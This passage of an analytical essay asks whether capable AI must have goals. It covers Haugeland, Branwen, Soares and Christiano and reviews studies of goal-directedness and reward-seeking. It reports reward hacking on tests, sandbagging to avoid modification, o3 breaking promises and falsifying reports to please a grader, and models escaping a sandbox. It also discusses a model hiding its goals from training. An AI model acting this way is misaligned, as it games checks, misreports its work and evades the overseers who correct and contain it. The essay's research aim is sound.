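### The view that intelligence requires caring

Some philosophers agree that intelligence requires goals and conclude that computers aren't intelligent. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that understanding ordinary stories and conversation depends on having a life of one's own that can go well or badly. Hubert Dreyfus had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people pick out the relevant facts in a situation because they have bodies and needs, which computers lack. Yudkowsky starts from much the same premise, but he assumes that machines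 can become very capable and concludes that they will have goals.

Enactivists, who regard thinking as part of how a living thing keeps itself alive, trace caring back to life itself. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and the sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to survive. In a related argument from 2024, Johannes Jaeger and colleagues said that an algorithm works on problems somebody has already defined, while an organism has to find out what is relevant in a world that doesn't come divided into problems. They argued that no algorithm can fully capture this ability.

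Bruiger (2021) argues for a strong form of the view in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* Things matter to organisms because organisms depend on their surroundings and can die. A machine that doesn't maintain itself in this way is a tool, and its intelligence belongs to the people who made or use it. This includes ordinary robots, even though they have bodies. Bruiger compares such a tool to a machine that pitches baseballs. Using the word "pitching" for both the machine and a human player hides most of what the human is doing.

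This is partly a matter of definition. Bruiger says that, biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive, so all living things are intelligent. By that definition, a dandelion is intelligent but a theorem prover isn't, even though it finds proofs. It is also odd to attribute all the intelligence to a system's makers when the system proves theorems that none of them could.

The patients are a problem for Haugeland's version. If reasoning well required caring how one's life goes, the police officer and the professor should have lost far more of their ability than they did. A defender could say that they understood the questions because they had once cared, or that some concern remained. The patients are less of a problem for Bruiger and the enactivists, because the police officer's body was still keeping itself alive, however little he seemed to care. But then the requirement is about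 metabolism, and they have to explain how metabolism helps a person answer a question about a story.

We can also check the consequences of Haugeland's claim about stories, because language models can now explain why a character feels ashamed or what she stands to lose. Someone who agrees with Haugeland must say either that the models care about something or that their explanations involve no understanding. The second answer is possible, but it means that a machine could explain characters in this way without caring about anything.

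The view is stronger as a claim about autonomy. A tool's user can decide which problems are worth solving, but a machine that had to look after itself for years among unforeseen events would need some way of deciding this itself. Bruiger thinks such a machine might have to be an artificial organism, produced by some form of selection, and that it would then have its own goals, which could conflict with its makers'. Trying to automate everything could therefore end in a loss of control.

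## Learning: whether training for ability produces goals

A reasoner may not need to pursue goals in the world, but the most capable machines might all do so because of what people build them for and how people train them. Similarly, flying doesn't require feathers, but every bird that flies has them because of how birds evolved. The arguments for expecting capable machines to have goals concern what sells, what helps a system learn, and what it takes to finish a long task.

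### Why people build machines that act

The economic argument is that an AI that acts should sell better than one that only advises, unless it is much worse in other ways, because it saves its user the work of carrying out the advice. People mostly want things done, and want advice only as a means to that. As Branwen puts it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, we want to be at our destination more than we want good directions from Google Maps.

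Amdahl's law implies that the advantage of dropping human checks grows as machines get faster. Suppose an AI takes an hour to write a program and a person takes an hour to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 1.01 hours instead of 2. Without the check it would take 36 seconds, so a firm that keeps the check is about a hundred times slower than a competitor that drops it.

The person may also stop contributing. In advanced chess, humans play each other with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

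Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online page for their book, that AI companies are openly trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. This part of the argument has turned out to be right, as agents that write software and run errands online are now ordinary products.

Shah draws a weaker conclusion from the economic argument. If people have goals, then a person and a machine working together should pursue those goals, but the machine need not have them itself. For example, someone could decide each morning what an AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Such an AI could be extremely useful without having any long-term goal, though Shah doesn't claim that it would be safe, since a powerful planner could do a lot of damage in a day.

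In the discussion of *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah also points out that a chance of catastrophe makes a system less economically efficient. Suppose an agent would earn $100 million more than a tool, but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, which is more than the extra earnings. But if the company running the agent would have to pay for only $5 billion of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, so it will still choose the agent. Shah accepts that people might build such systems anyway, because they underestimate the danger or are racing each other.

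Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offered a different picture of what people would build. In its "services" model, advanced AI consists of many systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One service is developing new services. Together, these systems could do whatever a general agent could, including improving AI itself, without a single agent in charge. Branwen summarises the report as arguing that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

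The prediction of narrow systems has held up poorly, since the same general-purpose model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. The idea of bounded tasks has held up better, since a firm can ask a general model to translate a contract and the job ends with the translation. Drexler did not mean to deny that people would build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that anyone who could build well-behaved advanced AI, whether or not it was made out of tools, could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent.

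The economic argument therefore explains why agents exist, but it explains little about whether reasoning requires goals. For example, demand for self-driving cars explains why companies build them, but a program could know every road in the country without having the goal of driving.

### Why choosing might make a system smarter

Branwen's argument about skill is more relevant to reasoning, because it implies that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions. The skills that help a system choose actions should also help it choose what to compute, when to stop, and which data to learn from.

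Branwen gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing but answer. It therefore does as well as the tool when other actions don't help, and better when they do. Branwen adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring.

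Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an engineer wants to know what weight snaps a certain kind of rope, and knows only that it is less than 1,000 kilograms. If she tests new pieces with random weights, she will need about 2,000 tests, on average, to narrow the answer to a one-kilogram range. If she starts at 500 kilograms, then tries 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, she will need ten.

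Sometimes a system can hardly learn without choosing its own actions. A record of random movements by a robot arm would probably contain no successful grips, so a program couldn't learn to grip from it. The program has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which by Branwen's account made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

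These examples make a strong case for choosing one's data, but a weaker one for having goals. A machine could do the engineer's job by following the fixed rule "test the middle of the remaining range". Like Otter's rule about short clauses, this rule is good because of its results, but the machine could follow it without comparing results. It would also behave the same way whether or not anyone wanted strong rope.

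The system that chooses the training data can also be separate from the one that people end up using. Branwen points out that a program learning to tell cats from dogs will learn more from 50 photos of each than from 99 dogs and one cat. If a second program picks a balanced set of photos, the classifier will be more accurate but no more of an agent than one that learned from a bad selection.

The proof has a gap too, because it allows the best agent to be one that only answers questions. Similarly, the best tennis player in Europe must be at least as good as the best in France, because France is in Europe, but could still be French. The proof also doesn't show whether training will find the best agent.

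Branwen also uses "action" very broadly, to include deciding which part of a picture to examine. Almost every modern language model acts in this sense, because it uses attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to some parts of the input than to others. The argument is quite convincing if its conclusion is only that good reasoners will learn to control their own computations. But then, like the five-step argument about theorem provers, it shows only that they are agents with respect to those computations.

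Branwen accepts that systems of this kind are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". The history of language models supports this view. They first acquire broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, and reinforcement learning then makes them better at using it.

### Finishing a long task

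The argument from long tasks is the one that Soares called almost tautological. Its premises are roughly these:

1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. To finish it, a system must find a new way to the same outcome whenever something blocks the old one.
3. A system that does this reliably wants the outcome, in the sense that it behaves as though it did.

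In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares adapts an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the same way in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

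Some evidence links these traits to success. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports tests of language models on simple artificial tasks meant to measure persistence, adaptability and similar traits. One measure of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 (the maximum is 1) with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. This is what Soares would expect, but newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a high correlation between two tests isn't very surprising.

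The second premise would not apply if an AI could write out the whole plan in advance, because nothing would have to adapt later. Soares had addressed this in an earlier comment about biological research, where the next experiment depends on the result of the last one. If each experiment can have three results and the project needs twenty experiments, a complete plan has 3^20 branches, or about 3.5 billion. The instruction "look at the results and think again" is far shorter, but then something has to do the thinking during the project.

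One reader suggested asking the AI at every step which action would be best. Soares's comment also anticipated this. If nobody can understand the recommended steps, he wrote, calling the system an oracle only makes people feel better, and they still have to make sure it is safe. This is a good reason not to trust such a system blindly, but not a reason to think the system wants the outcome, since it could answer each question well without caring about the next.

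Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to the third premise. A language model can already suggest ways around obstacles when someone asks how to get X. But whoever writes the prompt decides what the model "wants", and can change it by asking for Y instead. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on the AI having wants that people can't control or test for. Christiano complained that most of the argument's force came from "equivocating between definitions of want".

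Another participant replied that a want people can control is still a want, and that the next question is whether they can control it. This is a fair defence of what Soares wrote. But it is far from showing that an AI would take apart the solar system, because a want that lasts only as long as the request would be much easier to correct.

The persistence may come from outside the model. A simple program can keep prompting a model for the next step, as in the loop that Bengio and colleagues warned about. Each answer might take the model a few minutes, while the program runs for weeks. Together, the program and the model want the outcome in Soares's sense, just as a company can follow a ten-year plan with employees who think only about this week's work.

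Developers can also choose what to reward. A commenter on Soares's post imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. Suppose in one hour the AI can either write a clear progress report, which the person gives 8 out of 10, or repair an obscure fault, which gets a 5 but would save a month later on. Training on the ratings favours the report. It also doesn't reward a harmful scheme that would succeed only in the fifth month, unless the early steps happen to look good. The AI should therefore learn to do what the rater approves of, which is quite different from wanting the project to succeed.

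Short-horizon training of this kind clearly has a drawback, since nobody repairs the fault in the example. The commenter was unsure whether the drawback would be large. Training on final results has a drawback too, because each six-month attempt produces only one result to learn from.

Shah makes a related point about reinforcement learning, which usually takes place in episodes of limited length. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and a system can use each step either to earn one point on the task or to gather resources for later. A system that cares about what happens after the episode might spend three steps on resources and score 7. One that cares only about the episode scores 10, so training favours it. But this works only if the first system's concern for the future lowers its score. If it understood that training would change it after a low score, it could also score 10 and put off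 gathering resources.

Soares also claims that a system may end up wanting a different outcome from the one its trainers had in mind, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Among our ancestors, people who wanted good meals and admiring friends tended to leave more descendants. Yet people didn't want descendants as such, and they later invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the values the tests expected without solving the problem. Neither its users nor Anthropic had asked for this.

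### Whether models use the abilities they have

If goals came automatically with ability, we might expect a capable model to put all its ability into whatever task it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this with simulated building blocks. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it by

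GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

- R is the model's average result on the task.
- R₀ is the average result of acting at random.
- R* is the average result that the model would get if it made full use of its abilities.

A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor.

In one task, a model must build the highest tower it can out of two blocks. It may measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height. For a 9-centimetre block, the typical error is about 0.9 centimetres, which falls to 0.3 if the model averages nine measurements. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to find the height of a single block. They then calculated how high its towers would be if it estimated every block that accurately. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres,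 towers built with that accuracy would average 17.3, and the model's towers average 16.5 (these figures are invented). The model's score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but still fell well short of what it could have built.

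The models' ranking was roughly the same on each task, so the score seems to measure a fairly stable trait. The score was only loosely related to ability. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building towers to order, but no better than the others when it also had to plan them. A trained system can therefore be capable without being equally driven, as can some patients with brain injuries. This doesn't refute Soares, because the models that made less effort also got worse results than they could have. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how hard today's much stronger models try.

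The score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a low score doesn't prove that the model has no other goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers, in which case a model that measures too little may be pursuing a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also cites cases where models did worse than they could in tests, arguably to avoid being changed or watched.

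### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, usually an automatic process, to score what the model does. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to get a high score from the grader behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell them apart by changing what the model believes about the grader.

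Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They studied four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning for ability, without safety training. To give a version new beliefs, they trained it further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers about what the grader rewards. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model couldn't copy behavior from them. Putting the same information in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might suspect a test.

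In early trials, the researchers described the preferences of only one authority at a time, which didn't work. For example, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning from the documents that European law favoured a certain style of code, it concluded that the leadership must favour that style too. In the final version, the documents therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, while another copy learns the reverse. The researchers then compare how often the two copies use double marks:

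gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the rate for the copy that thinks the grader prefers double marks, and p₂ is the rate for the copy that thinks users do. A positive gap means the model tends to favor the grader's preference over users'.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest version of o3 and the latest. It grew whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the gap between them changed much less, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to everything they read. The trend was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

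Højmark and colleagues then tested whether the model would break a promise, a more serious behavior than its use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task it could complete only with that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

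| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed, showed the same pattern. The method also mostly gave the right answer for models the researchers had trained to please a known authority, but it did poorly with the one trained to please users.

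This is better evidence of a goal than the false proofs by the small DeepSeek prover, which might have been only a habit. After learning that the grader rewards honesty, the late version of o3 nearly stopped breaking promises, whereas a model with only a habit of breaking them would have continued. The documents had changed its beliefs about what earns reward, and its behaviour changed to match. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the model comes close to being an agent, though it needed further training to acquire the new beliefs.

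The result also fits a point Christiano made in reply to Soares. He expected a system that gets high reward in many different situations to be particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He thought this had more to do with general competence than with long tasks. The promise test was fairly short, so it supports Christiano's version of the argument at least as well as Soares's.

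Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. They don't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders to get something else, such as avoiding further changes. The experiment also can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of the training that produced it, because the late version of o3 was both more capable and further along in reinforcement learning. To show that ability itself causes reward-seeking, researchers would need an equally capable model that had never been trained on the outcomes of its actions.

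Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left the environment meant to contain them to get a better result. The argument from long tasks predicts this kind of behaviour, since the models treated their confinement as another obstacle. But the public doesn't know what the models were told to do, so it is hard to tell how much of their aim came from the prompt and how much from training.

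### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

Højmark and colleagues suggest that models learn to track the grader because doing so earns reward almost anywhere. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model and finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominate by the end. In the model, multiplying the variety of the training by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking.

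A simplified example with invented numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, each in one environment, such as a game or a type of programming task. If a strategy would have earned a reward in that environment, the round multiplies its weight by 1.1. At the start, the strategy "work out what the grader wants" has a thousandth of the weight of a habit that suits one particular environment.

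- With only one environment, both strategies grow in every round, so the habit still has 1,000 times the weight at the end.
- With 20 environments, each gets five rounds. The habit grows by a factor of 1.1^5, or about 1.6. The grader strategy grows in all 100 rounds, by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and ends up with 8.6 times the weight of the habit.

The result also depends on the model's starting tendencies. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already tends to do. If the grader strategy in the example started with a millionth of the habit's weight instead of a thousandth, it would finish with less than a hundredth. So developers might be able to prevent reward-seeking by changing the model before reinforcement learning begins.

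Working out what the user wants and doing it is another strategy that works in many environments. It gets as much reward as seeking reward does wherever the grader is right, so varied training should strengthen it too. Seeking reward does better only where the grader makes mistakes, such as when a proof checker accepts a false proof.

Training by prediction can produce something similar. If a fixed dataset contains wrong answers that people wrote, the best-scoring predictor will predict those answers, and it may need a detailed model of those people to do so. But, like Bengio's Scientist AI, a predictor trained on fixed data can't improve its score by influencing anyone. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection when a model can affect its grader, because the model can earn reward by changing the grader's verdict.
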